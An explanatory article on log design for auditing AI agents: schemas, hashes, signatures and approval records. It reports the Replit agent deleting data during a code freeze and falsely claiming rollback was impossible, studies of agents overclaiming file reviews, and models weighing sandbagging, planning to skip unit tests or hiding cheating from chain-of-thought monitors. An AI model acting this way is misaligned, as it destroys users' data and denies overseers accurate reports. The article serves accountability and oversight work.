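# Machine-readable, self-describing and tamper-evident logs for auditing AI systems

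## Logs, telemetry and audits of AI systems

An AI system that takes actions such as sending messages, changing files or making payments usually leaves a log of what it did and when. Engineers read these logs to find faults. Auditors, courts, regulators and injured customers read them to establish what the system did and who is responsible for it. A log is more useful to these outsiders if it is machine-readable (software can read it), self-describing (it explains its own layout and meaning) and tamper-evident (later alterations can be detected). The first two properties come from the design of data formats, and the third comes from cryptography.

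### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells a browser-based tool in which a language model writes and runs software at a user's request. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, was building an app with it when the app's live database lost its contents. According to SaaStr, the lost data included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so it existed only as text in the model's instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent's replies to Lemkin's questions included an admission that it had run unauthorised commands and a claim that a rollback would not work. The rollback claim was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

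Much of what the public learned came from screenshots of the agent's messages, which Lemkin posted on X and which SFist (2025) and other outlets passed on. The messages seem inconsistent. In those that 80 Level reproduced, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push`, which brings a database's structure into line with the program's code, because the database already appeared empty. Yet it also wrote that it had destroyed all production data. If the tables were already empty, that command did not empty them. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that Replit's user documentation already described the rollback feature. Readers argued over whether to blame the model, the vendor or the customer. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, partly explained the incident by saying that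 the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents.

An investigator would have wanted to know which commands ran against the database and in what order, what the database held before each one, whether any software checked the model's commands before they ran, and whether a person had approved them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for an agent log, lists nearly the same items for a postmortem on a deleted production database. A confession written by the agent doesn't establish any of these facts. Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from the one its agent works on, which prevents this particular accident. SaaStr also asked for an audit trail of every AI decision, code change and deployment.

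### Events, records and the software that writes them

An *event* is one thing that happened in or around an AI system, such as the model receiving a prompt, a program deleting a database table or a manager clicking "approve". A *record* is the stored description of one event, and a *log* is an ordered collection of records. *Telemetry* is data that a running system emits automatically about its own operation, such as response times and error counts. Much telemetry ends up in logs, but a log can also hold information that the system doesn't emit automatically, such as a reviewer's reason for refusing a request. A *trace* links the records of one task so that a reader can see which database call belonged to which step. A *schema* is a formal statement of the fields a record may hold, their types and their meaning.

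An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it, which is called the *harness* or sometimes the "scaffold". The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, the harness makes the call, returns the result to the model and usually writes the log. There can therefore be two accounts of the same work, one that the harness wrote as it made the calls and one that the model wrote when asked.

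*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' closing reports with the harness's logs of their tool calls across 5,851 sessions with developers. The reports mentioned about one in eleven actions, and a second model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The reports therefore can't replace the logs, though the omissions don't prove dishonesty, since summaries leave things out by design.

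*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report which files they have reviewed. The study gave file-review tasks to twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and used the transcripts to determine which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the transcript contained even one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient test, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The percentages may not carry over to other work, because all the tasks were file reviews and another model judged the wording of the reports. Comparing the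 reports with what the agents did depended on transcripts that recorded tool calls as they happened.

### Observability and auditing

*Observability* is the ability to work out what is going on inside a running system from the data it emits. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe current observability tools as serving cooperative operators, where a single party both produces and reads the data and has no reason to deceive itself. Such a party can keep one trace in a hundred, delete everything after a month and correct wrong entries by hand, and still find problems such as slow queries.

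An auditor comes from outside and deals with people who may gain from a particular answer. In the Replit dispute the vendor had a reputation to protect and so did the customer, and Anthropic, whose Claude models the agent used, was not a neutral party either. Whoever keeps the log in a case like this has both the means and a motive to improve it. (Auditors also inspect models before release and companies' procedures. Logs matter most to the kind of audit that looks back at what a deployed system did.)

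*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, which a system reaches when an auditor can establish whether it followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. *Auditability* is the system's property of producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do so. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A firm can commission an audit of a system that lacks auditability, but the auditors will not be able to establish whether the system followed policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines auditability as the principle that an agent's actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", which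 requires someone to decide which outsiders are authorised.

Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from their definition of accountability. But the law has other ways of making someone answer for harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the damage its agent caused, regardless of who approved the action. The injured party still has to prove the damage and that the agent caused it, but not who approved the action, so a detailed log matters less.

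*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that tools and traces are already the most visible part of agent oversight, and that adding more of them can be mistaken for accountability. An exhaustive trace may be unintelligible to the user, inaccessible to the third party who was harmed, or unconnected to any body that can order a remedy. A better log format could partly address the first two problems, but not the third.

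A firm's observability data may not be enough for an audit. According to Nian and colleagues, a dashboard may show every prompt and tool name but lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against editing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that instead writes evidence records for audit, which the monitoring tools then read. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is too strong if an outside party records the log's state soon after each entry. The log's keeper may have written false entries at the start, but cannot alter them undetected to suit a later dispute.

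### The document agent's email

A hypothetical case illustrates the requirements. A firm runs a document agent that can search and summarise the firm's files and send email. The firm requires an employee to approve any file before it goes outside the firm. On the afternoon of 3 November 2026, the agent emails a file to an outside address. Some weeks later, a client whose figures were in the file asks whether a person approved sending it.

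Nian and colleagues use a similar story, which is useful here because it is ordinary. The model requested the email tool, and the harness should have paused to ask an employee for approval. The employee agreed, refused or never saw the request, and the harness passed the message to a mail server. The firm would like to find that the employee agreed. Suppose its only record is one line of text from the harness, "email sent, approved". The line does not name an approver or tie the approval to this file and this address. The client also cannot know whether the word "approved" was there in November.

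### Three properties and their counterexamples

Machine-readable data has an explicit structure, so a program can pick out every email without an approval and get the same list each time. A screenshot of that line is not machine-readable. A vision model can transcribe it, but the model has to infer where one field ends and the next begins, and it cannot recover anything that was cropped out. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own recorder on synthetic workloads, a query on structured fields for guardrail decisions returned only relevant records, while text search had a precision of 0.013, or about one relevant hit in 77.

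Data is self-describing when it includes its schema, or a reference that readers can follow to the schema, so they can interpret it without private knowledge from the producer. The row "1793714520, 7, 2, 1" is machine-readable because any program can split it at the commas, but it is not self-describing. A reader might correctly guess that the first number counts seconds since the start of 1970, but only the programmer, who may have left, knows whether the 2 means two attachments, two recipients or the second kind of approval.

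An ordinary database table can have named, typed and documented columns and still not show whether someone has altered its contents. An administrator with write access can change "not approved" to "approved", and the table will look as if it had always read that way. Nian and colleagues give such a table as an example of a record that is convenient to operate but weak as evidence. Designers can make a record *tamper-evident*, so that a later check exposes any change. People often call this property immutability, but that term is too strong if taken literally, because whoever controls a disk can overwrite it.

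"Immutable" can also describe either the records or the schema, and the two are easy to confuse. A schema is immutable if a published version never changes and every revision gets a new version number. An audit needs both to be immutable. The failure is more obvious when the records can be edited, but editing the schema can also make an audit wrong. Suppose the schema defines approval code 2 in November as "approved automatically under a standing rule", and in January someone edits the same document so that code 2 means "approved by an employee". The record of the email is unchanged and passes every check on its bytes, but the client is wrongly told that an employee approved the email.

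### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The hash function SHA-256 takes input of any length and returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, while changing one letter unpredictably flips about half of the output bits. Some different inputs must share a hash, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method, which is infeasible. The client's lawyer could therefore hold the hash of the email's record without seeing the record itself. If the firm later produces the record, the lawyer can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. The comparison helps only if the firm cannot alter the lawyer's copy, because a person who can replace both the record and its stored hash leaves no mismatch. Swapping two fields in a record also changes its hash, even if the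 meaning stays the same, so both sides must agree on exactly how to write a record down.

A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the data, usually using the data's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their four-step integrity scale, above unprotected, append-only and hash-chained records, because a third party can verify a signature without relying on the system that produced it. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed these bytes, but not that their content is true. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, it also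 covers only the entries supplied, so checking signatures doesn't reveal that a record was never written. If the document agent's harness signs everything with its own key, the signature on the approval record proves only that the harness wrote "approved". Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want the approval to carry a signature or token that binds the approver's identity to the specific action, which in this case means one employee, this file and this address.

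## What a record must contain for an audit to reach a verdict

The client who asks about the email of 3 November wants a yes or a no, but the auditor needs several facts to defend the answer. Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible person or component, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record from alteration. For the email, s is the sending of a particular file to a particular address, and c includes the request for approval and any earlier attempts. The policy behind ν is the firm's rule that an employee must approve a file before it is sent outside the firm. The chain r runs from the mail tool through the agent to the employee who set the task.

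### Measuring the five parts

Each part of the verdict puts a requirement on the log. Nian and colleagues call these requirements action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity, and define measures for each. Suppose, for example, that the agent took five steps that matter to the policy: it searched a folder, read the file, asked for approval, received an answer and sent the email. The firm's log contains only the line "email sent, approved".

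Action recoverability has two measures:

- Action coverage rate = relevant steps with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant steps. The line touches the answer and the sending, so the rate is 2/5, or 0.4.
- Record fidelity = the average share of needed fields that the log holds, taken over the covered steps. Say the sending needs a tool, recipient, attachment and time, and the answer needs an approver, decision, subject and time. The line supplies one field in four for each, so fidelity is 0.25.

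A log that records every database call but omits the queries and results would score 1 on coverage and almost 0 on fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage concerns phases of work, where a phase is a series of consecutive steps of the same kind. The example has three phases: gathering (two steps), approval (two) and sending (one). *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases that the log reveals, here 2/3. *Gap burden* is the amount of work in the phases it misses, here two steps. The second measure is needed because a log that reveals nine phases in ten may have missed one step or a thousand. Phases matter because the final action may not show problems in the steps that led to it. In Nian and colleagues' version of the email example, a policy check blocked the first email the agent tried to send. The agent then changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor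 who sees only the customer query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent tried to get around the policy. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might, but Nian and colleagues leave that problem open.

The main measure of policy checkability is the share of the firm's policies for which an auditor can determine compliance from the log. Another is the delay between a violation and the first evidence of it in the log. The measure of responsibility attribution is the number of actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain, from the software that acted back to the person who started the task. The measures of evidence integrity are the four-step scale from unprotected to signed records and the time it takes to verify the records.

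A run counts as auditable when seven of these measures meet thresholds that the deployer chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system this way. One measure, the share of decidable policies, gives every policy equal weight, so a firm can raise its score by adding policies that are easy to decide. Another, action coverage, divides by all the relevant steps that occurred, including those nobody logged, so an auditor who has only the log cannot compute it. It suits tests in which the tester already knows what the agent did.

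### Why more logging does not replace a missing field

A *structural policy* is a rule that a program can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval from the user". Checking one against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. Nian and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a policy is undecidable from the log if a field it requires appears in none of the relevant records, however many events the log contains.

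To decide the policy, the auditor needs every field in the set. The auditor may pool fields from all the relevant records, so a recipient missing from the sending record might turn up in the approval record. But if no record holds the field, pooling cannot supply it, and adding more records with the same layout doesn't help. The paper describes this as "not a deep result", and it is true almost by the definition of a required field. In practice, though, it means that whoever designs the schema decides, before the first event, which questions an audit will be able to answer, because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace.

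To check compliance with the firm's rule about outgoing files, an auditor needs the recipient, the file and a reference to an approval. Without the recipient, the auditor knows that someone approved something and that an email was sent, but not whether it left the firm or went to the address the employee intended. If the approval reference is missing, the auditor knows where the file went but not whether anyone agreed to send it. Response times, token counts and a full list of the agent's searches would not help in either case.

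The proposition is slightly too strict for conditional rules. If the recipient is a colleague inside the firm, the rule never applied, and the auditor can find compliance without any approval field. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) handles such cases by defining the verdict over every complete run that could have produced exactly the records at hand. The verdict is a violation if all of those runs break the rule, no violation if none does, and unknown otherwise. Deleting records can therefore turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. Every run that fits the full records also fits the remaining ones, so a firm verdict from the remaining records must match the verdict from the full records. The argument depends on never treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

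Language models that read logs often reach a verdict even when the evidence needed for one is missing. Han gave a model packages of records from multi-agent runs after removing the decisive entries. With a generic prompt, the model returned a firm verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the records allowed none. In 138 of 1,152 comparisons, removing records flipped its verdict to the opposite one. When the prompt spelled out what evidence each rule required, the flips disappeared and unsupported verdicts fell to 53 of 533. Those figures cover only the answers the model completed, and it gave no valid answer for more than a fifth of the packages. Still, a firm has good reason to list the required fields for each policy before having a model audit its logs.

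Existing traces may not contain those fields. Han checked 156 published traces of multi-agent systems against four kinds of rule, which cover how agents route, accept, store and act on information. In 147 of the traces, the records were not enough to establish or rule out a violation of any of the four kinds.

### From one email to a claim about all of them

Firms seldom make claims about a single email. They say that "a person approves every external email", and a customer or regulator may want to check that. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

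1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

Before accepting an assurance engagement, accountants check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence. The definition adapts these checks. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails the first one, whatever the logs contain, because it gives no criteria for judging safety.

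The paper allows three verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that one action within its scope violated the policy. It is *supported* when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Contradiction is much easier to reach than support because one email that violates the policy is enough. But if the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, contradiction also requires that the log where the approval should appear is complete for the period in question.

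A hypothetical case, written for teaching, illustrates this. A firm's document agent is allowed to read one folder and email documents from it. Policy P-7, version 3, covers every email that sends an attachment to an outside address. Each such email must fall within a *grant*, which is a permission from a separate authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a separate log, and the gateway also computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. The audit tests the claim that all emails covered by the policy from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with it.

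In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

State B adds an email labelled tx-19. The agent's record of it refers to grant g-5531. The server logged at 10:02:11 that the user alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. Confirming the claim about March still requires the records for every other email to agree.

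In state C, the gateway delivered email tx-23 to press@example.net. The agent's record contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under alvarez's account, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant time and contains no grant that covers the email, so the claim is contradicted.

State D concerns email tx-31. The agent's record lacks both a grant and a correlation identifier, the shared reference that lets an auditor match entries in different logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The email may have had a valid grant, so the verdict is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor can report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping in its own right. (In a further state, the gateway shows an email that is missing from a validly signed agent log, which is a problem of completeness.)

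### Why a click is not a grant

In state C, alvarez may well have clicked "confirm", but the record of the click was written by the agent's own software, which the audit is examining. A bug or a hijacked agent could produce the same record without anyone clicking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this into a proof by comparing two possible histories. In one, a person approved the email. In the other, nobody did, but the agent's software recorded a confirmation anyway. The agent's log is identical in both, so an auditor who relies on it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so a careful auditor cannot give that verdict in the first either.

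A separate server settles the disagreement because it checks the person's identity itself and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. The grant also contains the recipient's address and the attachment's hash, so anyone can compare them with what the gateway delivered. A click on "Send this email?" does not show which recipient or file version the person saw, and the agent may change either one afterwards. AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent identity, likewise states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

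The proof assumes that the server keeps accurate records and that an approval from alvarez's account came from alvarez, so it fails if someone steals the password. In many firms, the people who run the agent could also gain access to the server. Exact approvals also give employees more requests to answer, although P-7 lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient so that a person can approve them together. In the November case, the firm would need to replace the word "approved" with a reference to a grant that the client's auditor can look up in a log the agent did not write.

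### Eight groups of fields

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a record layout with eight groups of fields, which cover an action from the model's proposal to its consequences. For the email, these fields hold the answers to the following questions.

| Field group | Contents | Question about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | What did the model ask to send, and to whom? |
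| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their results and the policy version | Which rule applied, and what did the check return? |
| Human approval | The approver, the prompt on the screen, the time and ideally a signature or token bound to the action | Who agreed, and to what exactly? |
| Execution | The exact command or call that the harness issued | What did the harness pass to the mail server? |
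| Effects | The return value, change of state, outside response or error | Did the mail server accept the message? |
| Context provenance | Sources the agent retrieved, with hashes; earlier tool outputs; the environment | What had the agent read before it acted? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and add-on packages | Which software was running? |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that made the request, the matching event in its log and the scope of its authority | Did another agent ask for this? |

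In an ordinary run, the model proposes an email, a check allows it, the harness sends it and the mail server accepts it, so four of these groups hold nearly the same information. When something goes wrong, they can differ, so a record that a call was allowed doesn't prove that the call ran. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records the decision before it answers. In 70 runs with injected faults, the service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting software's two-second deadline.

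The same service has an observation mode for trying out policies. When a policy would forbid a call in this mode, the service lets the call go ahead, but records the decision as "deny" and the *effective* decision as "allow". Someone who reads only the first field will believe the service blocked a call that went ahead.

*AgentTriage* (2026), a method for diagnosing security failures in agents, gives each action one of five statuses: attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. It never infers a missing event from what the policy required. So for the November email, an approval step in the agent's settings cannot replace a record that someone received the request.

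A good result cannot replace the other groups either. In one of Han's tests, a team of agents had to choose between answers based on reports, under rules that excluded unverified reports and counted copies of the same story once. When Han disabled one of those rules, the team still reached the correct answer in 43 of 72 runs. Similarly, the client's file may have reached the right person without anyone's approval.

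Extra fields take little storage but are harder to fill. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the eight-group layout took 476 bytes per event, against 272 for a plain log. Nian and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, describe a tool that intercepts each call before it runs, which adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The tool captures the tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, but for responsibility it captures only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of agents and people behind the request.

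*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list but uses "intent" to mean the task or instruction that links an action to a purpose a person approved. In the table above, "intent" means the call that the model proposed. An audit of the email needs both. If the employee asked for a summary to read before a meeting and the model proposed mailing the whole file to an outsider, an auditor would need the original instruction to see that the agent exceeded its task. The paper also calls for recording the state of the delegation chain at the time of each call, because the final access token alone doesn't show how the agent got its authority. It rates links between an action and its sources as the fields that take the most resources to record and search.

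### Which system acted

A record can describe an action fully and still leave the auditor unsure which system took it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two examples from 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, but the product's name stayed the same. In May, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. (A *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a developer supplies with every use of a model.) An investigator whose records contained only the product's name could not have separated the conversations before either change from those after it.

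Each record, or each session that records refer to, therefore needs identifiers for the exact model version, system prompt, tool definitions and policy version. Tool definitions are the descriptions and parameter lists that the model receives for each tool. They matter because a model may use the email tool differently once its description no longer mentions that outside addresses need approval. The layout by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes the policy version and hashes of the agent's code, but does not list the model version or system prompt. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for identifiers of the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval gate. An auditor can compare these identifiers with the versions in force to test the claim that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented.

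A hash can identify a system prompt, but someone must also keep the text, and even that text may be incomplete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that in benchmark tests, the task, the harness and the model provider can each contribute instructions, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. A firm can record the instructions that it and its harness supply, but it usually has to rely on the provider's reports for the model version and anything the provider adds.

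### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their records. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. But the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

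The best argument for keeping the reasoning text is that some facts appear nowhere else. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it. OpenAI's o3 model did something like this in a published test when it weighed underperforming on purpose before giving an honest answer. Ezell and colleagues cite another OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. They also expect such text to help investigators work out how a *prompt injection* (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads) succeeded. If the November file contained a hidden instruction to mail it to an outsider, the reasoning might be the quickest way to find out.

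Software for monitoring chains of thought is also improving. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring model and tested it on 15,971 chains of thought. It beat general-purpose language models by 1.32 to 30.57 points on fine-grained judgements. A firm that discards the text loses whatever a better monitor could later find in it. However, these scores measure how well a monitor classifies the text, not whether the text reveals what drove the model.

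*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that people tend to confuse: whether the reasoning is visible, whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer (*faithfulness*), and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behaviour (*monitorability*). In one experiment, three language models acted as a jury on other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the analysed models, it agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three of the analysed models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis it accepted claimed, plausibly, that hidden null characters overflow a buffer, but the functions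 involved all stop at the same character and no overflow occurs.

In another case from the same study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning added anything. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) similarly stresses that the value of monitoring depends on both the information exposed and the reader. Many firms do not receive the full text of the reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, a provider's summary may drop the hedging and self-correction in the raw reasoning, making it look more coherent than it was.

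Variability is the weakest argument for leaving a model's reasoning out of the record. An audit needs the text the model produced at the time, even if another version would have written something else. Investigations include email bodies, although those vary too. Privacy and contracts are more serious obstacles, because reasoning can repeat a client's figures at length and a firm cannot log what its provider withholds. Where the contract allows it, it is sensible to store reasoning separately from the action records, with tighter access and a field that marks it as raw text or a summary.

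A verdict on whether a policy was followed should not depend on the model's chain of thought. If the harness saved the text at the time, it proves that the model produced those words before the tool call, but not that they caused the call. The sentence "the user has approved this" in a chain of thought does not count as the user's approval. A chain of thought that shows no misconduct doesn't prove that the model behaved well, either. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

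### What no field settles

Even perfect records leave some questions open. In the constructed case, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that no record can establish what alvarez understood or intended, or who bears legal responsibility. Recorded fields can narrow the first question. The prompt on the screen shows what information was available, and a half-second gap between the prompt and the click suggests that nobody read the attachment. However, a five-minute gap may mean careful reading or time away from the screen. Requiring a separate approval for every action could make matters worse, since people who face many requests may start to trust the system and approve them by habit.

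Other questions stay open because the policy is vague. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. No fixed set of fields can settle whether a disclosure breaks this rule, because a job title and a town may identify one person and not another, depending on what the recipient already knows. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies and leave such rules as an open problem.

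A firm can replace the vague rule with a checkable one, such as that no file tagged "client data" may leave without a grant. It can also run a classifier over each outgoing file and record the result. The log can then show that the file had no tag or that the classifier passed it, which is less than the original rule required. For the November email, good records could show that a named employee approved sending this file to this address. A person has to read the file to judge whether it gave away too much, so the firm must also keep a copy that matches the recorded hash.

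## Records that carry their own structure and meaning

Even if the firm's log has every field needed to audit the November email, the auditor still needs to know which field each value belongs to and what it means. Only the programmer knows this for the bare row "1793714520, 7, 2, 1". Data formats are self-describing to different degrees, depending on how much of this information they store with the data.

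### Degrees of self-description

Let the four values be the time of sending, the number of the tool, the basis for approval and the number of files. A usable record would also need the recipient and the file's hash, but four numbers make the bytes easy to count. JSON, the text format that most web software uses, puts a name in front of every value:

`{"time":1793714520,"tool":7,"approval":2,"files":1}`

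This takes 51 bytes, compared with 16 for the row without spaces. CBOR, a binary format with much the same structure, takes 34. A standard CBOR tag, which adds one byte, can mark the first value as seconds since the start of 1970. In both formats, the auditor can tell that the 2 concerns approval, but not what kind of approval it stands for. Neither format lists the fields a record should have, so a missing or misspelt field causes no error.

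Apache Avro, a binary format common in large data pipelines, writes the whole schema once, in the header of each file. The records then don't need field names or types, because software reads the values in the order the schema lists them. The email record shrinks to 8 bytes. A minimal schema for it takes 168 bytes, which is 21 times the size of one record but adds only about 0.2% to a file of 10,000 records. The schema stays available as long as the file does, but anyone who extracts a single record gets 8 bytes they can't interpret without the schema.

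A record can instead carry a reference to its schema. Avro's encoding for single records puts 10 bytes before the data, 8 of which are a fingerprint of the schema. Firms that stream records between systems often run a *schema registry*, a server that stores schemas and gives each one a number. In the format that the software company Confluent made popular, each record carries this number and a marker, which together take 5 bytes. JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data, lets a schema have an identifier that records can include. Google's Protocol Buffers format puts field numbers in the data and field names and types in a *descriptor*, a machine-readable copy of the schema that the sender can supply separately.

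References to schemas save space, but they can break. If a firm shuts down its schema registry, an auditor can no longer look up schema number 41 there, and a new registry may give that number to another schema. A JSON Schema identifier usually looks like a web address but may not lead to a page. The registry also usually belongs to the firm being audited. The simplest remedy is to copy every schema the log refers to into the package the auditor receives.

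Even a complete schema may describe only structure. If it defines `approval` as an integer, it doesn't explain what the value 2 means, and `time` could be when the model requested the email or when the mail server accepted it. A *shared naming convention* addresses this with a published list of names, including their definitions, units and permitted values, that many producers agree to use. JSON-LD, a web standard, instead adds a *context* that maps each short name in a record to a globally unique identifier, so one firm's `approval` and another's `consent` can point to the same definition. With either method, the auditor could find out that code 2 meant "approved automatically under a standing rule".

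| Form of the email record | Size in bytes | What the reader must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bare row | 16 | Names, types and meanings |
| JSON | 51 | The list of required fields; meanings |
| CBOR | 34 | The list of required fields; meanings |
| Avro file | 8, plus at least 168 per file | Meanings, unless the schema explains them |
| Avro record with fingerprint | 18 | The schema |
| Avro record with registry number | 13 | The schema and the right registry |
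| Protocol Buffers | 12 | The descriptor |
| JSON-LD with a 22-character link | 87 | The context and the definitions it points to |

### When the schema changes

The schema of a log that runs for years will change. A change is *backward compatible* if software built for the new schema can read old records, and *forward compatible* if software built for the old schema can read new ones. An auditor who uses current tools to read older records depends on backward compatibility.

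Avro achieves this by giving the reading software both schemas, the writer's from the file header and the reader's own. Suppose that in January the firm renames `approval` to `approval_basis`, drops `files` and adds `recipient`. To read the November record, the software does the following:

1. It decodes the bytes in the order of the writer's schema.
2. It matches fields by name. If the reader's schema lists `approval` as an alias of `approval_basis`, the old value goes into the new field.
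3. It discards `files`, which the reader's schema no longer has.
4. It gives `recipient` the default value from the reader's schema, or stops with an error if there is none.

Default values that are convenient for a dashboard can mislead an auditor. If the new field were `approved_by_person` with a default of "false", the auditor would see "false" beside every November email, including those that an employee had approved, and could not tell from the output which values had been recorded. With a default of "null", which the schema defines as "not recorded", the auditor would correctly reach a verdict of undecidable.

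Protocol Buffers matches fields by number, so its documentation tells developers never to reuse the number of a deleted field. If the firm reused the deleted `files` field's number for a new field called `risk_level`, an email with one attachment would appear to have a risk level of 1.

Compatibility rules cover field names, numbers and types, so they can't detect a change in a field's meaning if its name and type stay the same. A published version therefore must not change, even if it contains a mistake.

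### The same bytes with the opposite meaning

Suppose the firm's software rates the risk of every outgoing email. In November, it records `"risk_level":3` for an email sent without an employee's approval. The schema defines 1 as low risk and 3 as high, and the firm's policy requires approval at level 3. In January, the firm adopts its incident team's scale, in which 1 is the most severe, and an engineer edits the definition in place so that 3 means low risk. An auditor who reads the record in February concludes that the email needed no approval and misses the violation, although nobody changed the log and the engineer may not have meant any harm.

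As with the edited approval code, every check on the record's bytes still passes. A compatibility checker also reports no errors, because the field is still an integer from 1 to 3.

The record should therefore commit to its schema as well as to its own contents. Let S be the text of the schema, r the record and H the hash function. If the harness writes H(S) into r before it computes H(r), the record's hash depends on the schema too. If someone later replaces S with an edited text S′, the auditor's software computes H(S′) and reports that it differs from the stored H(S). To hide the edit, they would also have to change the hash stored in r, but that would change H(r), which a tamper-evident log exposes.

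A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, four times the size of the Avro record above. To save space, the harness can write the schema's hash once per session, in the opening record, and later records can refer to that record by its hash.

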